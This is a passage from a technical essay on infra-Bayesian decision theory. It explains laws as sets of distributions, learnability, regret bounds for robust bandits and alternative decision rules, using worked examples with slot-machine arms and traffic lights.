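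The scale matters when the members disagree about how probable the observation was. If one distribution assigned it a probability of 0.5 and another 0.01, Diffractor and Vanessa argue that the agent should not treat both as equally good after seeing it. Generalized Bayes' rule discards this difference, as Cattaneo complained. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps it, so later choices make less difference under a member that assigned the observation a low probability.

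*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements the rule for simple repeated choices. The program stores only the corners of the set, which is enough because the update is linear and creates no new corners. When the set has a single member, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one.

### Why consistency does not restore exploration

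A consistent agent carries out its original plan, and in the two-arm example the maximin plan is to avoid the unknown arm in every round. The agent therefore sees only payments of 0.5, which were certain under every θ, so all the scales stay at 1 and all the offsets at 0. After 9,000 rounds, it still has its original credal set and the same reason to avoid the unknown arm.

Even free evidence may not be enough. Return to the doctor whose trial of a new treatment cured ten patients out of ten. For a given θ, the scale is now θ^10. The plan was to keep the old treatment after every other trial result, so the offset is 0.5·(1 − θ^10). Adopting the new treatment therefore has the value

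0.5 − θ^10·(0.5 − θ),

while keeping the old one has the value 0.5. The worst θ for adopting is about 0.45, where the expected loss is 0.000017 cures per patient. Under generalized Bayes' rule, the possible loss would still be 0.5. The infra-Bayesian rule makes the danger about 30,000 times smaller, but the doctor still refuses, because maximin will not accept any loss below 0.5 in exchange for a possible gain.

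Sometimes such a refusal is reasonable. Aryal and colleagues test an agent on two arms whose chances of paying may change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulls the second arm and would not switch even if the first kept paying more. They defend this by arguing that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payments. This defence does not apply to the unknown arm, because its chance of paying is fixed and its past payments are therefore evidence about future ones.

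Their other experiment measures how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the better arm occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, compared with about 610 for a Bayesian agent that had assigned them a prior probability of 1%. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times, while a Bayesian agent's was 0.4.

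Offsets can make an agent explore if the designer includes them from the start. In the two-arm example, give each θ an offset of 10,000 − V\*(θ), which is 5,000 at θ = 0 and 0 at θ = 1. The worst case is then 5,000 for "always safe" and 9,768 for the policy with 464 trials. Each figure is 10,000 minus the policy's worst-case regret, so maximin with these offsets is the same as minimax regret. The updating rule would never produce these offsets, because it adds only what the agent's own plan would have earned in other branches, not what a better-informed agent could have earned. The offsets also depend on the rewards, so the set no longer describes only what the agent believes about the machine.

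The alternative is to restrict the priors. One policy is to pull the unknown arm until it first fails to pay, then switch to the safe arm for good. Compared with always playing safe, this gains 5,000 if θ is 1 and loses at most 0.5 on average for any other θ. If every prior in the set gives θ = 1 a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, the policy has a better worst case than never trying the arm. As with Rinard's urn, a very small minimum probability is enough, but someone has to decide which hypotheses receive one.

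## How infra-Bayesianism divides ignorance between hypotheses and a prior

An infra-Bayesian agent can be ignorant in two ways. It may not know which of several hypotheses is true, in which case it can give each one a probability, as a Bayesian would. Each hypothesis may also leave some matters open, and the agent assigns no probabilities to those but plans for the worst case. Whether it ever tries the unknown arm depends on which kind of ignorance the designer uses to describe that arm.

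### Laws and regret

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis takes the form of a law, which assigns each policy a credal set over histories. A history is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A law is usually built from a set of environments, each of which fixes the probability of every observation given what has happened so far. Each environment, combined with a policy, produces one distribution over histories, and the law's credal set for that policy contains these distributions and their mixtures. For example, a law might put an arm's chance of paying between 0.3 and 0.7. If a policy begins by pulling the arm, the probability of an initial payment ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 across its credal set. If a policy never pulls the arm, its histories contain no payments from that arm.

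The value of a policy π under a law Λ is its worst-case expected reward:

V(π, Λ) = the smallest expected reward over the distributions in Λ(π).

Let V\*(Λ) be the highest value that any policy achieves under Λ. The regret of π under the law is then

V\*(Λ) − V(π, Λ).

In the previous section, regret measured the shortfall against someone who knew θ, the unknown arm's exact chance of paying. Here it measures the shortfall against someone who knows the law but not what will happen within it.

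Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe this as a game in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. An adversary first picks the true law from a class that the agent knows. In each round, the agent picks an arm, the adversary picks any distribution that the law allows for that arm, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. If the adversary picks distributions that are better for the agent than the worst the law allows, the agent may earn more than V\*(Λ). The regret defined above assumes a worst-case adversary.

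Kosoy and Pathak contrast this standard with those in related theories, which compare the agent with the best action for the true environment or the best fixed action in hindsight. The difference can be large. In the earlier example, the two arms' chances of paying may vary from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.4 to 0.8. An agent that always pulls the second arm has zero regret under a law that states only these limits. If the chances turn out to be 0.7 and 0.4 in every round, the agent earns an average of 0.3 less per round than if it had pulled the first arm, but so would anyone else who knew only the law.

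### What it means to learn a class of laws

A class of laws is learnable if there is a single family of policies, one for each number of rounds N, whose average regret per round approaches zero under every law in the class as N grows. Some papers define learnability similarly, but have the agent discount future rewards less and less instead of increasing N.

The agent need not find out which law is true. In Kosoy and Pathak's game, the adversary might use only some of the distributions that the true law allows. The agent then cannot distinguish the true law from a stricter one, but this does no harm because the agent does not need to learn about distributions that the adversary never uses.

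If an agent learns a class of laws and the world obeys one of them, the agent's long-run average reward is at least what that law guarantees to someone who knows it, even if the law doesn't describe most of the world.

Learnability is also a weaker requirement than narrowing the bounds of a credal set. Regret must vanish under each law, but the convergence can be pointwise instead of uniform, so it can take much longer under some laws than under others.

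### A prior over laws

Suppose the agent gives each law Λ_i a positive prior probability ζ_i. It then chooses the policy with the highest weighted value:

ζ_1·V(π, Λ_1) + ζ_2·V(π, Λ_2) + …

The agent takes the worst case within each law and a weighted average across laws. As with a single prior over θ, the policy with the highest weighted value also has the lowest weighted regret, because V\*(Λ_i) does not depend on the policy.

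*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* presents the central theorem as an extension of a classical result about Bayesian agents. If a countable class of laws is learnable and the prior gives every law a positive probability, the policies optimal for that prior learn the class. The proof has four steps and assumes that each round's reward lies between 0 and 1.

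1. Because the class is learnable, some family of policies has an average regret that approaches zero under every law.
2. The weighted average regret of this family also approaches zero. For any small ε, a finite number of laws have a total prior probability of at least 1 − ε/2. The other laws contribute at most ε/2, since the average regret is never more than 1. Over a long enough horizon, the average regret under each of the finitely many laws is also below ε/2.
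3. The optimal policies have the lowest possible weighted regret, so theirs approaches zero too.
4. Regret under a law is never negative. The average regret under any one law is therefore at most the weighted average regret divided by that law's prior probability. This probability stays fixed as the horizon grows, so the regret under each law approaches zero.

The last step also gives a weaker regret bound for laws with a lower prior probability. If the weighted average regret is 0.001, the average regret is at most 0.01 under a law with prior probability 0.1. Under a law with prior probability 0.001, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. The agent may therefore need a much longer horizon to learn an improbable law.

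We can see this with the machine from the previous section, which has a safe arm that always gives 0.5 and an unknown arm that gives 1 with chance θ. Suppose the only laws are θ = 0 and θ = 1, and the second has prior probability p. One pull of the unknown arm reveals which is true. Over N rounds, trying it gains N/2 if θ = 1 and loses 1/2 if θ = 0, so the optimal policy tries the arm when p is greater than 1/(N + 1), which is true for any positive p if N is large enough. If p is one in a million, an agent with 10,000 rounds never tries the arm, but an agent with two million rounds does.

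### One law or many

Now let θ be any number from 0 to 1. A designer can describe this ignorance in several ways, which lead to different behaviour.

One option is to use a single law under which the unknown arm may pay with any chance in each round. The best guaranteed reward is 0.5 per round, so an agent that always pulls the safe arm has zero regret. A class with only one law is always learnable, because the agent can follow that law's best policy immediately. By this standard the agent has learned everything it needs to, although it never pulls the unknown arm. Requiring the chance θ to stay the same in every round does not change this if the law still allows every value of θ, because the worst case is still θ = 0.

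The designer could instead write one law for each value of θ. The exploring policy from the previous section learns this class, but always playing safe does not, because its average regret under the law θ = 1 stays at 0.5. If the class has one law for each of the 101 values 0, 0.01, ..., 1, the theorem implies that the optimal policy for any prior with positive weights also learns the class.

These laws can leave the distribution of rewards partly unspecified. Kosoy and Pathak show how to rewrite an ordinary bandit problem so that each hypothesis fixes only the mean reward of each arm and allows every distribution with that mean. Any agent that learns the new class also learns the original one with the same regret. An agent can therefore leave the shape of each arm's distribution open, though it still has to learn the mean.

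A third possibility is to use a separate law for each lower bound a, under which the unknown arm pays with a chance of at least a in every round. The best guaranteed reward under such a law is a or 0.5, whichever is larger. If the true chance is always 0.8, every law with a up to 0.8 is true, and the strictest of them, with a = 0.8, gives the strongest guarantee.

These laws allow the chance to change, so the agent has to keep checking. The policy that tries the unknown arm 464 times and then commits would fail under the law a = 0, because an adversary could let the arm pay in all 464 trials and never again. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent would earn 464 instead of 5,000.

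*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a policy that avoids this. The agent pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far and tries the others less and less often. Against the same adversary, the unknown arm's average falls to 0.5 after 464 rewards and 464 failures, and the agent goes back to the safe arm. Those 928 pulls earned as much as the safe arm would have. Later trials of the unknown arm become so rare that the average loss from them approaches zero. The essay uses this policy to prove that a countable class of laws is learnable whenever each law's constraints in a round depend only on the arm pulled in that round.

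An agent with these laws learns only how low the unknown arm's chance might be. Suppose a third arm pays 1 whenever the unknown arm would have failed. If the true chance is 0.1, the new arm pays 90% of the time. But a lower bound on the chance does not rule out a chance of 1, in which case the new arm would never pay. The agent can therefore ignore this arm and still have low regret under every law in its class. The table shows the average reward per round that each class guarantees in the long run with all three arms, assuming its laws include the relevant values.

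| Laws about the unknown arm | True chance 0.8 | True chance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One law that allows any chance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One law for each lower bound | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| One law for each exact chance | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Merging hypotheses into one law does not always stop the agent from exploring. We could merge the laws θ = 0 and θ = 1 by mixing them with equal probabilities, instead of allowing either without assigning probabilities. The optimal policy would still try the unknown arm once, but its regret would change. Measured against the mixture, its regret is zero, because no policy does better under that law. Against the two original laws, its regret is 0 if the arm gives a reward and 0.5 if it does not. The optimal policy depends only on the overall mixture, while regret also depends on how the designer divides that mixture into laws.

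### A law that allows anything

The most permissive law allows any observations and rewards, whatever the agent does, so every policy has a worst-case reward of 0 under it. If the agent includes this law in a weighted prior, the law adds the same amount to every policy's score, and the other laws alone determine the choice. We might have expected it to paralyse the agent, because it resembles the vacuous credal set, which stays vacuous whatever data arrive.

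The effect is different if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which law is true. Aryal and colleagues distinguish a classical mixture, which weights the hypotheses and averages their values, from a Knightian mixture, which uses no weights and takes the worst value. The table compares the two for three laws and three policies over 10,000 rounds. Law A allows anything on either arm. Law B allows anything on the unknown arm but guarantees 0.5 from the safe arm. Under law C, the safe arm gives 0.5 and the unknown arm always pays 1.

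| Beliefs | Always safe | Always unknown | Unknown until it first fails, then safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Law B | 5,000 | 0 | 4,999.5 |
| Law C | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 95% A and 5% C | 250 | 500 | 500 |
| 95% B and 5% C | 5,000 | 500 | 5,249.5 |
| A or C, no weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B or C, no weights | 5,000 | 0 | 4,999.5 |

With 95% of the weight on law A, the agent ranks the policies as it would if it were certain of law C. Without weights, law A reduces every score to 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer any policy.

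Law B still affects the choice of policy, because its worst case depends on the policy. It gives the agent a reason to be careful with the unknown arm, but testing the arm loses only 0.5 in the worst case. A 5% chance of gaining 5,000 easily outweighs that loss, so the weighted agent tries the arm, while the agent without weights refuses to risk even 0.5.

A law influences the choice of policy only as far as its worst-case value differs between policies, and in proportion to its prior probability. Suppose one of a person's hypotheses is that a meteor may strike tonight, in which case the only thing that would still matter is having said goodbye to family. If this law has a small prior probability, it might justify a short phone call. If the person instead has Knightian uncertainty about whether the law is true, it could determine how they spend the whole day.

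Designers can combine the two kinds of mixture, as Aryal and colleagues did in their experiment with possible losses of 1,000. Their agent had Knightian uncertainty only about whether the world was risky, and ordinary probabilities for which arm paid more often. When almost all the worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4%, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that had assumed they were almost all safe and always chose the arm that looked best. However, the Knightian agent had higher regret in safe worlds, as described earlier. Knightian uncertainty between laws is therefore useful when a mistake would be very harmful and the designer does not trust any probability for it, but it is a poor way to represent something the agent could safely find out.

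### Why have probabilities between laws but not within them?

In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that any averaging over the possibilities within a law, as opposed to over the laws themselves, leads back to the Bayesian setting, where guarantees cover only environments that match something in the prior. For the first section's law that even-numbered flips land heads, averaging might treat the odd flips as tosses of a fair coin. If the odd flips all land tails, this prior gives the observed sequence a probability that shrinks to zero. The standard guarantee then does not apply, even though the even flips land heads as predicted.

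A Bayesian agent may still succeed without a general guarantee. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to sequences that a short program can generate. If the even flips always land heads, a predictor with this prior learns to expect that, whatever happens on the odd flips. The 2011 paper left open the case in which the even flips are random with a fixed bias. An infra-Bayesian agent can state either regularity directly as a law, so its guarantee does not depend on such a theorem.

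Other readers have questioned assigning probabilities to laws. In an online discussion, one pointed out that the definition of regret has three layers: probabilities over laws, Knightian uncertainty within each law, and probabilities within each distribution. This reader found it strange to treat the choice of law as random when regret for each law is defined by the worst case. Another asked what could justify probabilities over laws when laws are used because the truth lies outside the agent's hypotheses.

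Kosoy replied that, although the agent cannot describe the truth in full, its class probably contains a law that describes it more coarsely. A designer could start with a simplicity prior over detailed hypotheses, which would be impossible to compute with, and replace each hypothesis with a manageable law that describes it more coarsely. Each law would get the probability of the hypothesis it replaced.

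This explains where the numbers could come from, but they are not the probabilities that the laws are true. If the unknown arm's chance is 0.8, the laws "at least 0.5", "at least 0.6" and "at least 0.7" are all true, yet the weights of all the laws in the class must sum to 1. The weight of a coarse law is the probability of the detailed hypothesis the designer derived it from, and the law may also hold in many worlds where that hypothesis is false.

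Kosoy's other interpretation, which avoids this difficulty, is that the weights express how much the designer cares about low regret under each law. Complex laws get less weight because they should be harder to learn. A single regret bound for all laws usually requires a limit on their complexity. Without that limit, the bound has to be looser for more complex laws, and a prior is one way to arrange this. The optimal-policy theorem allows this interpretation because it requires only that the weights are positive and sum to 1.

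The agent can also do without a prior. Kosoy pointed out that average regret and worst-case regret are both standard in reinforcement learning theory, and that her own papers prove bounds on worst-case regret. For example, her *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) looks for algorithms whose expected regret stays below a stated limit for every hypothesis in a class.

### Sets of priors over laws

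Kosoy also suggested replacing the single prior with a set of priors. If Z is the set, we can define the regret of a policy as

the largest value, over all ζ in Z, of ζ_1·Regret(π, Λ_1) + ζ_2·Regret(π, Λ_2) + …

If Z contains one prior, this is the weighted regret used in the theorem. If Z contains every prior, it is the worst-case regret over the class, because the largest value comes from putting all the weight on the law with the highest regret. Sets between these extremes could express partial confidence in the weights.

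Unlike the priors in earlier sections, a vacuous set of priors over laws does not stop the agent from exploring, as long as the agent minimizes regret. With one law for each θ, the agent faces the same choice as in the previous section, where minimizing worst-case regret favours exploring and maximizing worst-case reward favours the safe arm.

Requiring every prior in the set to give every law a positive weight does not help the agent that maximizes reward. In the earlier example with the laws θ = 0 and θ = 1, let Z contain every prior in which p, the probability of θ = 1, is strictly between 0 and 1. By the theorem, policies that are optimal for any one of these priors learn the class. But at any horizon N, the set contains priors with p less than 1/(N + 1), and under these priors trying the arm is not worthwhile. As p approaches 0, the expected reward from trying the arm once approaches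 N/2 − 1/2, which is less than the N/2 from playing safe, so the agent never tries the arm.

The imprecise Dirichlet model fails with imperfect tests for a similar reason. Here each prior would lead to exploration if the horizon were long enough, but no horizon is long enough for all of them. As before, requiring some minimum probability restores learning but means giving up full ignorance.

### Irreversible actions

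Not every class of laws is learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two environments. In the first, one particular opening move leads to Heaven, where the agent receives the best possible outcome in every later round, and any other opening move leads to Hell, where it receives the worst. In the second, the results are reversed. Suppose that Heaven gives 1 per round and Hell gives 0, and that the agent makes that particular move with probability q. Its average regret is 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second, so it is at least 1/2 in one of them. A longer horizon does not help, because the agent cannot undo its first move.

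Each of these environments is also a law that allows just one distribution for each policy, so the infra-Bayesian class is unlearnable too. An agent with a prior can still choose the move that is more likely under that prior to lead to Heaven, and no policy does better under that prior. But the theorem gives the agent no guarantee, because the proof starts from a family of policies that learns the class, and none exists here. The essay calls irreversible actions a serious open problem for both classical and infra-Bayesian theory, because the real world is full of them, and death is the most obvious example.

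Most positive results therefore assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. The essay reports Kosoy's proof for laws with a finite number of hidden states, in which each action limits the possible probabilities of the next state. A class of such laws is learnable if every law in it is "communicating", meaning that for any two states, the agent has a policy that eventually takes it from the first to the second with probability 1, whatever the adversary does within the law. Kosoy notes that weaker conditions also work, such as always being able to return to the starting state.

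The condition applies to the laws, so a law can fail it even when the real world would not trap the agent. For example, suppose a robot can leave a room through a door that always opens. If one of its laws does not specify how the door behaves, the adversary may keep it shut, so entering the room is irreversible under that law. Leaving out details usually makes a law easier to write down, but it can also remove the information that makes exploration safe.

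### Learnability as a test of decision rules

Kosoy has also used learnability to ask whether an agent could follow some rule other than maximin. She considers rules that score each policy using only the credal set over short stretches of history that the law allows for that policy. The score must change continuously with the set. Under maximin, it is the lowest expected reward in the set. A class of laws is learnable under a rule if one family of policies approaches the best possible score under every law in the class.

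Maximin passes this test for a broad range of communicating laws with finitely many states. So does a weighted combination of the best and worst cases:

t × (highest expected reward) + (1 − t) × (lowest expected reward),

where t is a fixed number from 0 to 1. For an arm with a chance between 0.2 and 0.9, t = 0.4 gives a score of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. This agent would still prefer a safe arm that gives 0.5, but would switch to the unknown arm if t were 0.5, which raises the score to 0.55.

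Rules under which enlarging a credal set never lowers its score also seem to pass. An agent that follows such a rule can assume that whatever the law leaves open will turn out in its favour. Kosoy does not consider this very interesting.

Other rules that look reasonable fail in general. One adds the worst cases for two different reward functions. For example, someone might score a job by its worst expected income plus its worst expected effect on health, even if no single distribution produces both. Adding an optimistic rule of the kind just described to maximin also fails in general, although the weighted combination is an exception.

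Kosoy asks whether any continuous rule passes the test besides the weighted combinations and the optimistic rules. Another such rule could lead to a useful generalization of infra-Bayesianism. If there is none, maximin would gain a new kind of support, because, as far as Kosoy knows, axiomatic arguments for decision rules, such as Savage's, have never used learnability. But the weighted combinations would gain the same support, so someone who prefers t = 0 needs a further reason, such as wanting a guarantee that holds however the unspecified matters turn out.

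## Regret bounds when each hypothesis is a set of distributions

A class of laws is learnable if average regret eventually vanishes, however long this takes. Kosoy and her co-authors have proved bounds on the speed of learning for repeated choices in which one round does not change what the next round offers. Kosoy first called these problems imprecise bandits, and later papers call them robust bandits.

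### The robust bandit game

The game is the same as in the previous section. An adversary first picks the true law. In each round, the learner picks an arm, the adversary picks a distribution that the law allows for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome. The adversary's choice of distribution may depend on the arm and on all earlier rounds. The learner computes its reward from the arm and the outcome, using a formula it knows.

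As before, regret compares the learner with someone who knows the true law. Over N rounds, regret is N·V\* minus the learner's expected total reward, where V\* is the highest reward per round that any arm guarantees under that law.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy gives the example of a city's traffic lights. Residents of a suburb drive to the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. Each day a controller sets how long each light stays red and green, then counts the trips on each road and calculates the total waiting time. A law fixes the average number of trips from the suburb and on the third road, but not how the residents divide between the beach and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

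Suppose each pair of lights runs on a 90-second cycle. A driver who arrives at a random time at a light that is red for r seconds of the cycle waits r²/180 seconds on average. With 1,000 trips a day from the suburb and 500 on the third road, 45 seconds of red in every direction gives the best guarantee, a total wait of 22,500 seconds a day however the residents divide. If the third road carried only 250 trips, the controller should cut the red on the suburban routes to 30 seconds. The controller therefore has to learn the two averages but doesn't need to predict where the residents will go.

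### Why not compare with the best arm in hindsight?

The theory of adversarial bandits usually measures regret against the fixed arm that would have earned the most over the rounds played. Suppose all the residents drive to the beach every day. In hindsight, the controller should have given the beach road more green and kept the third road almost always green at the cinema. If every light must last at least ten seconds, this would have cut the total wait to about 15,300 seconds. The equal setting has a hindsight regret of about 7,200 seconds a day, although its regret against the law is zero.

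That comparison assumes that the residents would have made the same trips whatever the lights did. In the robust game, the adversary responds to the arm, so we can't tell from the record what another arm would have produced. Hindsight bounds for infinitely many arms also require each round's reward to vary regularly with the arm, for example linearly. Kosoy requires only that the credal set vary regularly, so drivers may change their behaviour abruptly when a light passes some threshold. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a theorem that in some problems with several steps per round, regret under the stricter hindsight standard must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

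With few arms, hindsight regret remains a good standard. The best fixed arm earns at least what the law guarantees, so low hindsight regret implies low regret against the law. Kosoy and Pathak note that Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, therefore has regret of about √(kN) with k arms over N rounds. With a million arms, this bound guarantees nothing until the millionth round, so the newer results matter when there are too many arms to try each one.

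### Kosoy's bounds for linear laws

Kosoy handles infinitely many arms by assuming that each law restricts only the mean outcome, through linear equations. In the traffic example, one equation sets the sum of the average number of trips to the beach and the average number to the cinema equal to a constant. A vector of D numbers describes each law, and the possible vectors form a compact (closed and bounded) set.

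Her algorithm keeps a list of the laws that are still consistent with the data. It finds the law on this list with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that law's best arm repeatedly. Once the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the list substantially, the algorithm removes the laws that do not fit and starts again. If the rewards match the guarantee, the learner is already earning as much as it should. If they keep falling short, the results contradict the law and the algorithm drops it. The algorithm is thus optimistic about which law is true, while assuming that the adversary will do the worst each law allows.

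Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most proportional to

(R/S) · D² · W^(5/6) · √N,

plus a term that hardly depends on N. Here W is the number of independent equations. R is large when the equations respond much more strongly to some changes in a law's parameters than to others. S measures how far the laws are from a geometric borderline case, which is easiest to see in a small example.

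Imagine a machine with a dial that the learner can turn to any x from −1 to 1. Each round produces two readings, y₁ and y₂, which always form a point in a disc of radius 1. The reward is y₁. A law says that the mean readings add up to c·x for some constant c and leaves the rest open. For each dial setting, the possible mean readings lie on a straight line where it crosses the disc. If their sum is m, the guaranteed reward is

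m/2 − √(1/2 − m²/4).

When m is 1, this is 0, and overestimating m by 0.01 raises the promised reward by 0.01. When m is 1.4, the line barely cuts the disc, and the same error raises the promised reward by 0.05. For a point on the line just outside the disc, S is the point's distance from the disc divided by its distance from the part of the line inside the disc. S is 1 if the line passes through the centre, 0.71 for m = 1, 0.14 for m = 1.4, and 0 if the line only touches the disc. Kosoy and Pathak call the requirement that S stay above a fixed positive number "transversality".

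Regret can grow much more slowly if false guarantees are always easy to refute. Suppose a false law guarantees at least as much reward as the true law, but the arm that is optimal under the false law is not the best one. If the mean outcomes that the two laws allow for that arm are always at least a distance g apart, the adversary cannot satisfy both laws. Kosoy shows that regret then grows as (ln N)/g instead of √N. When the number of rounds N rises from ten thousand to a hundred million, √N grows a hundredfold and ln N only doubles.

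She also proves that the parameters are not artefacts of the algorithm:

- Ordinary linear bandits are a special case, and known results for them show that regret must grow at least as fast as D·√N.
- For any N, there is a class of laws with S at least proportional to 1/N whose regret is at least of order N^((d−3)/(d−1)), where d is the dimension of the space of arms. This is √N for d = 5 and N^0.9 for d = 21.
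- If R is as large as N^1.5, regret can be proportional to N, so average regret does not fall at all.

The example with small S also shows why the laws use equations. As its lines approach the borderline, each law turns into an inequality that constrains the mean outcome only to one side of a plane. For such laws, no bound of the form N^q can hold with the same q below 1 in every dimension.

### A general measure of how hard a class is to learn

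Appel and Kosoy drop the linear equations and allow any class of laws. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary bandits and reinforcement learning. A good learner should either earn nearly the best reward or collect evidence about which law is true. The coefficient measures how much regret can remain when the evidence is weak.

Let M be the learner's current prediction for every arm, and let M(a) be the predicted distribution for arm a. The coefficient is

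dec(ε, M) = min over p, max over μ, of E[V\*(Λ) − r(M, a)],

where μ must satisfy E[D²(M(a) → Λ(a))] ≤ ε².

The learner chooses p, the probability of playing each arm a. An opponent chooses μ, weights on the laws Λ that add up to at most 1. r(M, a) is the predicted reward of arm a, and D is the Hellinger distance between distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. The opponent looks for laws under which much more reward is available than the learner expects to earn, but that are hard to detect from the outcomes of the arms the learner plays.

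The two-arm machine, whose safe arm pays 0.5, shows the trade-off when the only laws are θ = 0 and θ = 1. Suppose that the learner currently predicts that the unknown arm never pays. If it tries that arm with probability q, the opponent can put a weight of at most ε²/q on the law θ = 1. The remaining regret is

q/2 + ε²/(2q).

The first term is the loss from trying the arm if it is bad, and the second is the risk of missing it if it is good. The sum is smallest when q = ε, where it equals ε.

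The distance is zero whenever the law allows the predicted distribution, no matter what else the law allows. If an arm keeps giving a reward of 0.8, a law that requires a reward of at least 0.7 fits perfectly, so the data do not count against it.

The coefficient leads to the bound

regret ≤ 2N · dec(ε) + estimation error,

where dec(ε) is the largest value for any prediction M, and ε shrinks roughly as 1/√N if the predictions are good. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, regret therefore grows as √N. If it is proportional to √ε, the bound is N^(3/4), while the best lower bound that Appel and Kosoy prove is √N. The gap between the two is wide, but the results still identify classes that are too hard. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no learner can keep regret below N^q for any q less than 1.

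The predictions come from a simulated betting market with one bettor for each of a finite number of laws. A bettor makes money if their law is true and the market's predictions violate it. The market sets its predictions so that total wealth stays constant. No bettor can therefore keep winning, so the predictions must eventually fit the true law. With a million laws, the total squared error stays below about 19 with 99% confidence, however many rounds there are.

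A prediction can fit the true law and still be too high. If the law guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm that always yields 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 is consistent with the law, but it might lead the learner to choose that arm. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever rewards fall short of the predictions.

For linear laws, this method reduces the dependence on dimension from D² to D. It also covers problems in which each round is an episode of several steps, with finitely many states and actions. For these problems, the regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, whereas the best earlier bound grew as the 2/3 power. The laws used in that proof are inequalities, so inequalities do not always prevent learning. However, Appel and Kosoy do not show that a computer could run the learner in reasonable time.

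### A learner that a computer can run

Kosoy and Pathak solve this problem for a special case of the linear setting. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball of any dimension. The reward is linear, and the equations are linear in the arm and the mean outcome together, as they are for the dial. Their learner has a regret of about √N, and its running time grows polynomially with N and the size of the problem. Since √N is unavoidable even for ordinary linear bandits, only the logarithmic factors and the dependence on other parameters could be improved.

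The first algorithm is simpler and has regret of about N^(2/3). For the dial, we can write each setting and its mean outcome as a vector (1, x, y₁, y₂). The equation y₁ + y₂ = c·x confines these vectors to a three-dimensional subspace. The learner uses an ellipsoid, which starts as a tiny ball around zero, to approximate the part of the subspace it has seen.

1. It divides the rounds into blocks of about N^(2/3) and keeps the dial fixed within each block.
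2. Before each block, it treats a mean outcome as possible for setting x only if the vector (1, x, y₁, y₂) lies in the ellipsoid.
3. If some setting has no possible outcomes, the learner plays it. Otherwise, it plays the setting with the best worst case among the outcomes it considers possible.
4. After the block, it averages the readings. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid towards it. Otherwise, it changes nothing.

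The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner at first underestimates what the adversary can do and therefore overestimates the reward it can guarantee. This makes the algorithm optimistic in the same way as Kosoy's earlier one.

To see where the power 2/3 comes from, take a million rounds split into 100 blocks of 10,000. Averaging over a block leaves a random error of about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. If the average falls inside the ellipsoid, the learner earned roughly what it was promised, so its regret is about 0.01 per round, or at most about 10,000 over all such blocks. If the average falls outside, the learner may have lost as much as 10,000 in that block. However, each such block stretches the ellipsoid, increasing its volume by at least a fixed factor, so the number of these blocks grows only with the logarithm of the block length. Shorter blocks would make the averages noisier, while longer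 ones would increase the possible loss each time an average falls outside.

The dial example also shows why the learner need not find the true law. Suppose that c = 1, so the best setting is x = 1, with a guaranteed reward of 0, and that the adversary has so far produced mean readings of 0 and x. These readings also fit a stricter law, under which y₁ is always 0 and every setting is equally good. The learner might then turn the dial to −1, where the true law allows a reward of −1. As long as the adversary keeps y₁ at 0, the learner earns 0 per round, which matches the best guarantee under the true law. If the adversary switches to a reward of −1, the learner does badly for one block, but the new average reveals a direction it had not seen. Without noise, this could happen at most three times, once for each dimension of the subspace.

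The faster algorithm ends a block early, as soon as the readings are far enough from the ellipsoid given how many there are, so it uses a very bad setting for only a few rounds. It also scores each setting against every outcome in the disc, with a penalty for outcomes far from the ellipsoid. Its bound grows as 1/S² and does not involve R, and the learner does not need to know S. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the improvement from N^(2/3) to √N after they gave it their notes.

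Small changes to the setting make efficient learning impossible under standard assumptions about computation. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for three changes:

- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, as they do when there are finitely many outcomes and we represent the mean outcome by its probabilities.
- The arms form a cube or another polytope.
- The arm can change how the outcome enters the equations.

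In each case, even finding the best arm for a known law is NP-hard. For the cube, Kosoy and Pathak use the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Each corner of the cube represents one division, and the best arm gives the best division. An efficient learner would therefore solve this problem efficiently, which nobody expects to be possible. They also construct a class for which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

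These limits exclude fairly ordinary problems. In the traffic example, the arms form a box because each light has its own minimum and maximum duration, and the waiting time is not linear in the durations. Kosoy's earlier theorem guarantees low regret for this problem, but the efficient algorithm does not apply.

### How these conditions compare with near-ignorance

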